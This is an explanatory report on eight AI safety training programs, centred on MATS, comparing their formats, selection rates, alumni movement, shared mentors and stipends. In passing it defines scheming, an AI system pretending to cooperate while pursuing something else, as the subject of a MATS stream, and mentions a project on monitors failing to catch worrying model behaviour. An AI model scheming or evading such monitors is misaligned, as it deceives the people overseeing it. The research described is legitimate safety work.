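# MATS and the Other AI Safety Training Programs

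## What each program offers

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers never intended. The field is young and universities teach little of it, so many newcomers learn it in short programs that nonprofits run in Berkeley, in London or online. MATS, a research fellowship, is one of the best known. Seven others are often mentioned with it, and a person may well attend two or three of these programs.

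The eight programs are easiest to tell apart by what participants do. BlueDot Impact teaches a course, and ARENA teaches engineering skills through set programming exercises. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, participants work remotely and part time on a research project, alongside a degree or a job. At MATS, LASR Labs, PIBBSS and Astra, they do supervised research full time.

### MATS

The nonprofit MATS Research runs MATS from offices in Berkeley and London. It pairs each fellow with a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually works elsewhere, either at an AI developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind or at a smaller research group such as Redwood Research. One or more mentors lead each stream, which has its own research subject and its own ranking of applicants. The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about four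 in five applicants get it, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. For summer 2026, MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. Its first autumn cohort followed from September 28 to December 4, as part of what MATS describes as a shift to three fellowships a year. MATS has scheduled the next winter cohort for January 19 to April 10, 2027, and the next summer cohort for June 1 to August 20, 2027.

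MATS stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" (ML is machine learning). The MATS Substack page still spells the name out that way, but the organization has mostly dropped the long form elsewhere. Its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, has only the four letters and the legal name, MATS Research. Some early fellows write "SERI MATS", after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where the program started. The old name would fit badly now, because Theory is only one of seven tracks, as MATS calls its broad research areas. The others are Empirical (machine-learning experiments on safety problems), Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building (for people who want to start organizations). The last two were new in autumn 2026.

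Applicants first choose tracks, answer a few written questions and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass this stage in the Empirical track take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing streams. The coding test alone takes three to five hours. In the other tracks, those who pass choose streams right away. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set further tests, and rank those they want. MATS makes offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

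Mentors therefore have a large say in who gets in. Officially, applicants must be at least 18 and need no experience of AI safety, but this is a poor guide to what a given stream expects. The Alignment Research Center, a small Berkeley group that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, wants applicants with a strong background in mathematics. MATS told applicants that a summer stream on when people can justifiably trust an AI system rated their fit as roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill.

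The streams' working arrangements vary about as much. Anthropic's mentors share one stream, in which researchers pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some for about a week, state their preferences, and from week two work with whoever pitched the project they were assigned. Fellows with the Alignment Research Center work in its offices, and most take on several projects. In autumn 2026, mentors set the direction for a stream that studied scheming, where an AI system pretends to cooperate while it pursues something else. A biosecurity mentor in the same cohort offered wide freedom over the topic and two half-hour meetings a week, but warned applicants not to expect help debugging code. The common minimum at MATS is one hour a week with the mentor. MATS's own research managers also meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled work. Fellows normally submit a research plan halfway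 through and present their work at a closing symposium.

MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to its *Summer 2022* page, and spent five weeks online before eight in Berkeley. By summer 2025, MATS had 98 fellows and had chosen 57 mentors from 115 applicants. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four in 2022 to 1.7 in 2025, and would fall to 1.2 under the 2026 plan. Each fellow may not get more attention, however, because some mentors in the big shared streams only co-supervise.

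Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part in MATS, and the program counts more than 220 research publications that it helped to produce, or about one for every three participants. This ratio doesn't measure the share of fellows who publish, because papers have several authors and the most recent fellows have had little time to finish theirs.

### Courses and set exercises

BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, teaches AI safety to beginners through online courses. Participants read assigned material and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. The primary aim is to learn the field's main arguments and research areas, and producing their own work is secondary.

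ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, has a narrower focus and teaches the programming that safety experiments require. Callum McDougall, a researcher at Google DeepMind, founded it, and the eighth iteration ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. Participants work in pairs through a fixed curriculum. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The second week covers transformers, the design behind today's language models, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a network. The third covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do. In the fifth week, participants build their own project.

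ARENA is a selective bootcamp. It selects for skill in Python and for the likelihood that someone will go into safety rather than general AI development, and its staff write that it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Of the 26 people who finished in June, 12 held a doctorate or were working toward one. Participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. That estimate may be unreliable, since it comes from people who had just enjoyed the course. One participant's comment is probably more informative. They said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

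### Part-time projects

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, connects newcomers with professionals who want help with a project. Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized it in its early days, when SPAR reported a first wave of 18 projects. According to SPAR, Kairos, an organization that builds up the AI safety field, took over with the spring 2025 round. By that autumn SPAR offered more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 mentees. The round from February to May 2026 had more than 130 projects, in biosecurity and policy as well as technical safety.

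A SPAR project lasts three months and takes 5 to 20 hours a week. Undergraduates and people in mid-career can apply. SPAR doesn't require prior research experience and says many successful mentees had none, although individual projects may require particular skills. Participants present to researchers from safety organizations at an online Demo Day. SPAR says on its *Research program for AI risks* page that most projects also lead to a paper or preprint with mentees among the authors, but it gives no count.

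AI Safety Camp is older and less formal. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal for the 2026 camp, Remmelt Ellen gave it a seven-year track record, which puts its start at about 2018. The camp also runs online for three months, but its projects come from people who want a team. A project lead needs an idea and what the camp calls "some research experience", and then picks the team members. The lead may therefore have only slightly more experience than the team, whereas a SPAR mentee can expect a mentor who works in the field professionally.

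The camp's range is also wider. Projects in AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, included a study of when simple classifiers fail to catch worrying behavior inside a model and a simulation of a market in permits for large training runs. Another project planned a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI, with a target of 1,000 subscribers, and another sought organizers to campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Participants may therefore finish with a paper, a piece of software or a campaign. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, an outside listing of events, put the number of public projects at 27 and the commitment at 10 hours a week. The number of projects the camp can host depends on donations. Early in 2026, Remmelt Ellen was raising money for another round, and estimated in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* that $40,000 would support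 25 projects and $70,000 would support 35.

### The other full-time fellowships

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research), run by the London organization Arcadia Impact, is similar in length to MATS but organizes the work very differently. Participants work in teams of three or four under one supervisor, and every team has to write and submit an academic-style paper. The next round runs for 13 weeks, from January 11 to April 9, 2027. Participants spend the first week reviewing a handful of possible projects and saying which they prefer, then spend the other twelve weeks on the paper. LASR Labs looks for machine-learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills but sets no other formal requirements. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and chemists and physicists with doctorates who had never worked on AI safety. Three papers by LASR Labs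 teams appeared in the main program of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The PIBBSS Fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits from outside computer science. Its fellows include neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, philosophers, economists and others whose fields deal with complex or intelligent behavior. The organization that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old initials. It began in 2022. After a summer 2026 round in London, it moved to Cape Town for its first winter round, from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 fellows.

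Applicants to PIBBSS should have a doctorate, be working on one, or have comparable research experience. They do not need to bring a project, because the program uses the interviews to develop one with them and to find a mentor. Each fellow does research that connects their own discipline to AI safety and presents the result at a closing symposium.

Astra belongs to Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses many AI safety organizations. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page describes a five-month program, though its timetable for the January 2026 cohort had a first part that ended in March, followed by a three-month extension. Astra has two streams. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* announcement, fellows in the empirical stream do machine-learning research with a senior mentor whom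 they meet weekly, and they also have a research manager, much as at MATS. Earlier fellows published an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese language model.

The second stream, Strategy and Governance, is new and has more than 25 mentors. It is meant for people who will identify what the field is missing and address it, possibly by founding an organization. Constellation cites a precedent from Astra's first cohort, when Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that later became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might develop. Professionals with several years in AI safety can enter this stream without a mentor and work on a neglected problem of their choice.

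Constellation's general page for Astra says that applicants need no prior AI safety experience, but the calls for its two streams are stricter. Applicants to the empirical stream need strong Python and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and some mentors want advanced knowledge. Constellation expects applicants to the strategy stream to have engaged with the field already. The table's experience column uses the more specific requirements where they exist. The cohort sizes are not all comparable, because SPAR and AI Safety Camp report the number of projects, while most other programs report the number of people.

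| Program | Length | Place | Time | Expected experience | Latest cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Varies by course | Online | Mostly part time | None | Varies by course |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | London | Full time | Good Python; some familiarity with AI safety | 27 started, 26 finished (summer 2026) |
| SPAR | 3 months | Remote | 5–20 hours a week | Relevant technical or policy background; no research experience | More than 130 projects (spring 2026) |
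| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | Online | About 10 hours a week | Depends on the project; leads need some research experience | 27 projects (early 2026) |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, then an optional 6–12 months | Berkeley and London | Full time, with rare exceptions | No AI safety experience; streams set their own demands | 120 fellows planned (summer 2026) |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | Full time | Machine-learning engineering and quantitative skills | Teams of 3–4 |
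| PIBBSS | About 3 months | Cape Town; London in summer 2026 | Full time | Doctoral or postdoctoral level, or comparable | About 20 fellows (winter 2026–27) |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley, with a smaller hub in London | Full time | Python and basic AI safety knowledge, or prior engagement with the field | More than 25 mentors in the strategy stream alone |

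## How people move between the programs

### The recommended route

The programs range from beginners' courses to full-time research, and their advice to applicants partly supports taking them in order. MATS suggests SPAR or PIBBSS for research experience, and bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good for technical skills. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that technical applicants complete ARENA's curriculum, which people can also study on their own. Someone who followed this advice would work through ARENA's exercises, do a part-time project at SPAR and then apply to MATS.

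MATS also meets possible applicants at the other programs. SPAR lists it among the organizations at the career fair that ends each round, and a MATS director gave a careers talk at ARENA in June 2026. SPAR's spring 2026 round ended in May, so participants could finish it before MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on June 7.

Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, followed part of this route. Cankaya studied AI hardware and its supply chains with one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS, according to an archived copy of MATS's home page. Cankaya now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on ways to verify how countries and companies develop and use AI. International agreements on AI would require such verification.

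One of MATS's research managers in London took another route. He left a physics doctorate in 2018 to become a software engineer, took BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course in 2024, and attended ML4Good in 2025. He then became a MATS fellow and later joined its staff. MATS published both stories about its own people, so they show that these routes are possible but not how common they are.

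### What LinkedIn profiles show

The best public data on this come from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships that Clay thinks could lead directly to a job. The nine include MATS, PIBBSS, and the fellowships of GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, and ERA, which Clay considers about as competitive as most of the others.

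| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Of the 218 people from MATS, 45 also did another fellowship, 33 of them before MATS and 15 after, so three must have done both. About 85% listed no earlier fellowship. Clay infers that the nine fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the "standard fellowship stream". This agrees with MATS's description of its fellows, who include undergraduates, doctoral students, senior engineers and policymakers.

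Among people who did MATS and another fellowship, more than twice as many did the other fellowship before MATS as after it. The pattern is the opposite at ERA, which led Clay to suggest that ERA works partly as a feeder for more advanced programs.

Clay also counted how many people had moved directly between each pair of programs. For MATS, the most moves were to or from SPAR (13), followed by AI Safety Camp (9), ARENA (7) and ERA (6). The counts combine both directions, but only 15 MATS alumni in the dataset did any fellowship afterward. If each of them went directly to just one program, at most 15 of the 29 moves involving SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA were out of MATS, and at least 14 were into it. Even if all 13 SPAR moves were into MATS, those people would make up only 6% of the MATS profiles.

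The true share is probably higher. Clay warns that people are less likely to list junior or less competitive programs on LinkedIn, so a MATS fellow may well have done SPAR or a BlueDot course and left it out. The dataset covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and its 218 MATS profiles are about a third of the 631 participants MATS now counts. It also doesn't separate early cohorts from recent ones. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, according to Kairos (2026), so the first MATS fellows had much less opportunity to attend it.

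The dataset misses some moves between programs because it covers only people from nine fellowships. LASR Labs, Astra, BlueDot, SPAR, ARENA and AI Safety Camp are not among them. A program outside the nine can appear only when someone from one of the nine lists it. If someone went from a BlueDot course to ARENA and then to LASR Labs, without attending any of the nine, the dataset would have no record of it.

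The data are relevant to MATS's advice about PIBBSS. Clay lists the ten strongest links between programs, and the weakest of them have four people each. The link between MATS and PIBBSS is not on the list, so at most four people in the dataset could have moved directly between them. This is unsurprising, because PIBBSS expects so much research experience. SPAR is the more realistic suggestion for an undergraduate who wants to get into MATS.

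### People who do two fellowships

Clay was surprised that 11% of people went on to another fellowship, since none of the nine is meant to be much more senior than the others, and wrote that this "doesn't feel enormously efficient". When someone who has already done one fellowship takes a place in another, there is one fewer place for newcomers.

A commenter replied that a fellowship is in effect money and mentorship for changing careers, and that it is reasonable for some people to do two, since some need about three months of this and others need six. Clay's data can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show whether people took a second fellowship to learn more or because they couldn't find a job.

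MATS's design gives the reply some support. About 75% of its fellows continue into the extension, according to MATS, and the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. MATS thus expects most fellows to need more than three months. They can get that time without applying elsewhere, which may be one reason so few do another fellowship afterward. If second fellowships are wasteful, extensions might be too, and Clay's count doesn't include them.

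Some people have also done MATS twice. Thomas Larsen, now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, attended in summer 2022 with one mentor and the following winter with another, according to the archived MATS page.

### How many places there are

MATS has too few places for most SPAR participants to go on to it. MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned website dated May 10, 2026, gives more exact figures for the summer 2026 cohort.

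The website names no publisher, but it almost certainly comes from inside MATS. It uses application records and mentors' evaluations from several cohorts, which an outsider would be unlikely to have, and it recommends changes to the next selection round. It also credits someone, by first name only, with spotting an error in the application form, and MATS's staff page lists a person with that name who runs the application process. Remarks about "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did part of the work. One page counts 638 applicants in the Empirical track at the last stage and another counts 791, perhaps because they define the group differently. It is safer to treat the results as provisional.

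According to the page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the stage where streams review applications, and streams ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 people, or 5.7% of applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. These figures seem sound, since they agree with MATS's published range and its plan for 120 fellows.

ARENA is about as selective. Its summer 2026 bootcamp drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous one. ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another, so the acceptance rate was either 5.3% or 6.1%. The larger number fits better, because ARENA also reports that eight of those selected could not attend and 27 people started.

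ARENA and MATS have similar acceptance rates, but different people apply, so one may be harder than the other for the same person to get into. ARENA can't prepare most of the people who want to join MATS, because it had about 30 places in a year when about 2,200 people applied to MATS. Far more people can use ARENA's curriculum than can attend the course.

SPAR is much larger than MATS. It had 309 mentees in autumn 2025, according to a copy of Kairos's home page. If MATS had given all 126 of its summer 2026 offers to those mentees, about three in five (183) would still have missed out. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 mentees in its latest round, which would widen the gap. MATS's move to three cohorts a year would not close it. Three cohorts the size of summer 2026 would produce about 380 offers, while two SPAR rounds of the latest size would take in more than 1,000 people.

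SPAR also turns most of its applicants away. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR cites these rates when it advises people to apply to many projects. Each application does bring another chance, but people who apply to more projects may also be stronger candidates. At MATS, according to the unsigned analysis, applicants who chose more streams had higher scores to begin with, and the number of streams made little difference once the analysis adjusted for those scores.

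Competition for SPAR has probably increased since then. Kairos reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. If each came from a different person, 500 places would mean an acceptance rate of about 8%, not far above the rates at MATS and ARENA. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, although the number of strong ones has risen too.

Some people who finish SPAR can find work in AI safety without going through MATS. Kairos, which runs SPAR, found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after attending one of its programs, and says that many of them had not attended any other organization's program.

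### Whether earlier programs help applicants

Someone who has done SPAR or ARENA may still have a better chance at MATS than someone who has not. No public data appear to test this directly. The closest evidence is a page of the unsigned analysis called *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, which compares how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant reported with whether any stream then ranked them.

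The page measures the strength of the connection by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked reported more kinds of activity than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 would mean that the count separated the two groups perfectly. The result was 0.525, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.501 to 0.547, so the count was almost no help in predicting whether a stream would rank an applicant.

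This is weak evidence about any particular program. The analysis counted categories, such as courses and research programs, so three research programs counted the same as one. The form did ask which programs applicants had attended, but it swapped the follow-up questions. Applicants who ticked "research program" got the questions about courses, and those who ticked "structured course" got the ones about research programs, so the details are reliable only for people who ticked both. MATS therefore can't simply use this form to compare SPAR alumni with everyone else.

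Applicants' time spent on AI safety did better, with an AUC of 0.597, although only 1,235 people gave a usable answer. The best of the three measures, with an AUC of 0.646, was a question that asked applicants to rank AI risks, which MATS scored against a reference ordering. Streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this question, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. An introductory course might help someone do well on it, but the question may also just identify people who already agreed with MATS about which risks matter most.

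References seem to matter more than the number of activities. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of the other applicants. No other type of reference showed as large a difference. Part of this difference is misleading because MATS collected references at the second stage, so applicants who had dropped out by then often had none. Among Empirical applicants who reached the last stage, having an AI safety reference predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.568.

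Still, an earlier program could plausibly help in this way. Many SPAR mentors work at safety organizations and could write such a reference after three months with a mentee. MATS also tells applicants that the strongest candidates have credible references.

The skills ARENA teaches may be more useful for getting into MATS than for doing well afterward. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, according to the unsigned analysis. However, mentors rated only the people who got in. If most of those people had high scores, their scores would have differed too little to predict much about their ratings.

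About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and streams ranked 15.2% of them, against 6.2% of first-time applicants. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that the relative difference is smaller, but still large, among Empirical applicants who reached the last stage, at 25.9% against 14.6%. Some returning applicants may have improved since they first applied, perhaps at another program. They may also have known the application form better, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied. The analysis doesn't show what any of them did between applications.

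### Moves in other directions

People also join the less advanced programs after they have entered the field. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA in June 2026 came from AI safety work or fellowships. The eight include independent researchers and people who had just finished another program, but ARENA doesn't give separate numbers for each. Six of the 26 had accepted full-time jobs in AI safety before the course began, so they used ARENA to prepare for those jobs rather than to get into a fellowship.

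People can also move back and forth between programs. Another of MATS's research managers took part in two MATS cohorts about two years apart and has led research at AI Safety Camp.

There seem to be no public figures for most pairs of programs, including how many BlueDot, LASR Labs and Astra alumni joined MATS, and how many MATS alumni joined LASR Labs or Astra. For AI Safety Camp, there are only Clay's nine links, which don't indicate who moved in which direction. For PIBBSS, there is only the upper limit of four that follows from Clay's list.

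Better data may come from Talent Commons, a database that Kairos is testing with several organizations in the United States. It would let programs and employers share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Kairos also hopes to use it for joint applications to research programs and for tracking what the programs achieve. People could see everything in their own profiles and opt out at any time.

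## Shared mentors, staff and offices

### Former fellows who become mentors

Some fellows later become mentors in the program they attended or in another one. SPAR normally wants mentors to have at least the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar. Professors and senior researchers can propose any project in SPAR's areas, but MATS scholars have to stay close to research they already do. SPAR lists MATS among the organizations its spring 2026 mentors came from.

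Two alumni profiles on the archived copy of MATS's home page describe this kind of career. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Her MATS paper, on steering a language model by changing its internal activity, won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. She then joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts at SPAR and MATS. Joseph Bloom was a fellow under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and as a LASR Labs mentor he published the interpretability paper *A is for Absorption*. He now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Satvik Golechha, another member of that team, has also supervised at LASR Labs recently.

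A fellow in one program can quickly become a mentor in another. Victor Gillioz, whom ARENA described as a MATS scholar, gave a guest talk at ARENA in January 2026. SPAR had already listed Gillioz as a mentor for the round that began on February 16.

Some former MATS fellows also now mentor new ones. Hubinger mentored Marius Hobbhahn in the winter of 2022–23, and Hobbhahn went on to lead Apollo Research, a London organization that studies scheming. Hobbhahn later mentored a MATS fellow who is now one of the program's research managers in London. Former Astra fellows have become mentors in their program too. Aryan Bhatt worked at Astra with Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, and now runs a team at Redwood. Both are on Astra's mentor list, as are Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean from its first cohort.

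The programs choose which alumni to feature, and none of them seems to publish the share of its alumni who become mentors.

### How many mentors the programs share

Public mentor lists give a better idea of the overlap. MATS's latest list, in *Find your fit in AI safety research*, names about 50 people for the winter 2027 cohort, and its separate *Anthropic* page names the 11 mentors in Anthropic's shared stream. In June 2026, Constellation's page for Astra listed 45 mentors. SPAR listed 122 for spring 2026, and two calls for applications from LASR Labs name 12 supervisors from its 2026 rounds. PIBBSS doesn't seem to publish a comparable list.

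Matching these names by hand in early December 2026 gives nine people who are on at least two lists.

| Mentor | Employer | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| David Africa | UK AI Security Institute | MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs |
| Mauricio Baker | RAND | MATS, Astra |
| Dave Banerjee | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | MATS, Astra |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | MATS, Astra |
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI | MATS, Astra |
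| Gary Abel | Fourth Eon Biosecurity | MATS, SPAR |
| Luis Cosio | SL5 Task Force | MATS, SPAR |
| Gabriel Kulp | RAND | Astra, SPAR |
| Andrew Draganov | Arcadia Impact | SPAR, LASR Labs |

Abel is in the table because Fourth Eon has a stream at MATS and, according to his biography on a page of MATS mentors, he leads the company's research. According to the same biography, he has mentored at SPAR, MATS and ERA.

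The four lists include about 230 different people, so the nine are only about 4%. The true figure is higher, because several MATS streams list an organization but no individuals. Two of these are Redwood Research and the Safe AI Forum, which each have five people on Astra's list. Shlegeris is one of the five from Redwood, and MATS gave him as an example of someone whose project a fellow might join in summer 2026. Jake Mendel, also on Astra's list, has a MATS mentor page that doesn't list a cohort.

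The lists also cover different periods, from SPAR's spring 2026 round to MATS's winter 2027 cohort, so someone on two lists may have mentored in the two programs at different times.

The programs share more employers than individual mentors. The UK AI Security Institute has two streams of its own at MATS, employs at least three of LASR Labs' 12 supervisors, and is among the employers SPAR names. Apollo Research and Google DeepMind also supply mentors to all three programs.

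Astra draws on a different group of mentors. Thirteen of its 45 mentors work at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and none work at the UK institute, Apollo or Google DeepMind. Astra and LASR Labs have no mentors in common, and Anthropic is the only employer that clearly appears on both mentor lists. Location probably explains much of this, since Astra is mainly in Berkeley and LASR Labs is in London. MATS has offices in both cities and shares mentors with both programs.

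### Shared offices in London and Berkeley

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared office where LASR Labs and ARENA both run their programs. According to LASR Labs, researchers from Apollo and from Pivotal, which runs another research fellowship, also work there. Nawab (2026), in an announcement of a LASR Labs round, placed BlueDot Impact there too.

MATS has close ties to LISA, but it is unclear how many MATS fellows still work there. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founded both organizations, and Kidd sits on LISA's board. ARENA reports that a participant in its sixth cohort mentioned meeting people from MATS at LISA. But MATS now has a London office with its own manager, and LASR Labs doesn't name MATS among the organizations at LISA.

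ARENA asks participants how valuable it was to be based at LISA. The average score out of 10 was 9.7 in the sixth cohort, 9.9 in January and February 2026, and 9.4 that summer. These scores can't show how much LISA adds, because the participants had not taken ARENA anywhere else. In the comments, a participant from the sixth cohort said the most valuable part was making connections with mentees from MATS, LASR Labs and other programs. Someone in the summer 2026 cohort liked being able to meet researchers and alumni of other fellowships "constantly and easily", and another found that eating with different people made it easier to ask for help.

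ARENA also asked the summer cohort to name the most valuable thing they had gained. Twelve of the 26 mentioned personal connections in AI safety, and 18 mentioned technical skills or knowledge. The most concrete benefit in ARENA's surveys was help with job prospects, though only for a few people. Six were being considered for jobs in the field when the course ended, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and LISA.

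Four participants said the same office was so crowded that it affected their concentration. Complaints included noise, talks held right next to the main working area, too little space to move around the desks, and delays at a new turnstile. ARENA attributes the crowding to LISA's growing popularity. Some participants enjoyed the bustle, which makes it easier to meet people but harder to work through five weeks of programming exercises.

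Constellation's research center in Berkeley has a similar social role, but Constellation runs its main fellowship itself. Constellation says the center has more than 300 visitors a week. The center offers shared daily meals, weekly seminars, workshops and conferences. Astra fellows work there, as do people on the Constellation Visiting Fellowship, which funds full-time AI safety researchers for three to six months. Constellation also has an incubator that gives new organizations money and operational help.

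AI companies use Constellation too. It helps run safety fellowships for some of them. Benton, Korbak and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI are on Astra's list through their employers' fellowships. Astra fellows can therefore meet possible employers over lunch, as ARENA participants can at LISA. Most MATS fellows in Berkeley work in MATS's own office instead.

### Staff and recruiting

MATS has hired many people who learned about AI safety through the less advanced programs. Of about 70 staff biographies on the MATS team page, ten mention BlueDot Impact. Eight of these people took its courses and two taught them. Four biographies mention AI Safety Camp, and two of those also mention BlueDot. One of the two is for a research manager who worked as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team for seven years, then changed careers in 2025 after taking courses from both programs. The true numbers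 may be higher, since staff can leave a course out of a short biography.

Most people in this group are research managers, for whom BlueDot was a way into a job at MATS rather than a fellowship. Another research manager had been a mentor at SPAR and a teaching fellow for BlueDot.

Some of the programs' leaders also have roles at other programs. Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot, is a mentor in MATS's winter 2027 track for founders. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, has recently supervised at LASR Labs. Connor Campbell chairs BlueDot's board and sits on LISA's. MATS's team page also lists him alongside MATS's board members.

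These connections help with recruiting. The MATS director who gave a careers talk at ARENA was Matthew Wearden, its interim head of growth. Hobbhahn gave another for Apollo. Other organizations also recruit at SPAR's career fair, so MATS doesn't have exclusive access to the people who attend these events.

### Whether the programs compete for mentors

The programs increasingly need mentors in the same months. LASR Labs' next round almost coincides with MATS's winter cohort, and Astra's current cohort overlaps with MATS's autumn and winter cohorts. Africa is on MATS's winter list, so if he supervised at LASR Labs again this winter, he would be working for both programs at once. He probably also worked for two programs at once in spring 2026, when SPAR and LASR Labs both listed him.

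Competition is strongest for well-known mentors. In autumn 2025, the most popular project at SPAR drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR says that high-profile mentors and prestigious organizations usually attract the most. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS scholars and still can't take everyone who does his trial research sprint. Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, planned to interview some of the people Nanda turned down. If Nanda spent more time on another program, MATS could probably find another mentor, but applicants would not see the two mentors as interchangeable.

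The evidence for a general shortage of mentors is weaker. MATS turned away about half of the people who applied to mentor in summer 2025. Some may not have been good enough, but MATS was clearly not short of volunteers. Only five of SPAR's 122 spring mentors are known to be on another program's list. Even if several more mentor unnamed MATS streams, the large majority would still not be mentoring for any of the other three programs.

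SPAR can do this partly because it accepts less experienced mentors. Someone who has just finished MATS is unlikely to lead a stream there, but can gain experience managing research by leading a SPAR project for 2 to 10 hours a week. AI Safety Camp requires even less of its project leads, only some research experience, so they too can practice supervising before a full-time fellowship would hire them to do it.

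It is unknown how many of these people later mentor at MATS. Africa and Cosio were on SPAR's spring 2026 list and are now on MATS's winter 2027 list. This is consistent with SPAR training mentors for MATS, but either of them may have mentored at MATS before. New mentors also have less time for their own research while they supervise.

The part-time programs probably add more supervision than they take from MATS. Astra competes more with MATS, because it also runs full time in Berkeley and recruits the same kind of senior researcher as mentors. MATS and Astra both list four of the nine shared mentors, more than any other pair of programs.

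## How the programs differ and compete

### Choosing between MATS, LASR Labs and Astra

Suppose an applicant had offers from MATS, LASR Labs and Astra. All three are full time and pay a stipend, but the terms differ.

| | MATS | LASR Labs | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $6,400 a month, or about $19,200 | £15,000 in total | $8,400 a month, or $42,000 |
| Research budget | Up to $16,000 a month (technical) or $8,000 (other) | No figure given | Up to $15,000 a month (empirical); $2,000 in total for travel (strategy) |
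| Housing | Free | From the stipend | Not among the listed benefits |
| Project | Usually worked out with a mentor | Chosen from a handful | Pitched by the host organization, or based on the mentor's priorities |
| Way of working | Mostly individual | Team of three or four | With a mentor |
| Extension | 6–12 months at $7,680 a month | None listed | None listed |

MATS also covers meals and travel. LASR Labs provides food and flights, but its stipend has to cover other living expenses in London. That stipend is £15,000, or about $19,500 at $1.30 to the pound, almost the same as the MATS stipend. The MATS offer is therefore worth roughly three months' rent more.

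Astra pays $2,000 a month more than MATS, but its fellows seem to have to pay their own rent. They would therefore come out ahead of MATS fellows in the first three months only if housing in Berkeley cost less than $2,000 a month. When Constellation launched Astra in 2023, it paid a stipend and also covered housing and travel.

Astra's funding is more certain, however, because it lasts five months. At MATS, funding after the third month depends on the extension, which MATS awards based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work during the main program. Fellows who don't get the extension will have to look for a job after three months. Those who do will have received $34,560 and three months' free housing by the end of the fifth month, and will have at least four more months of funding left.

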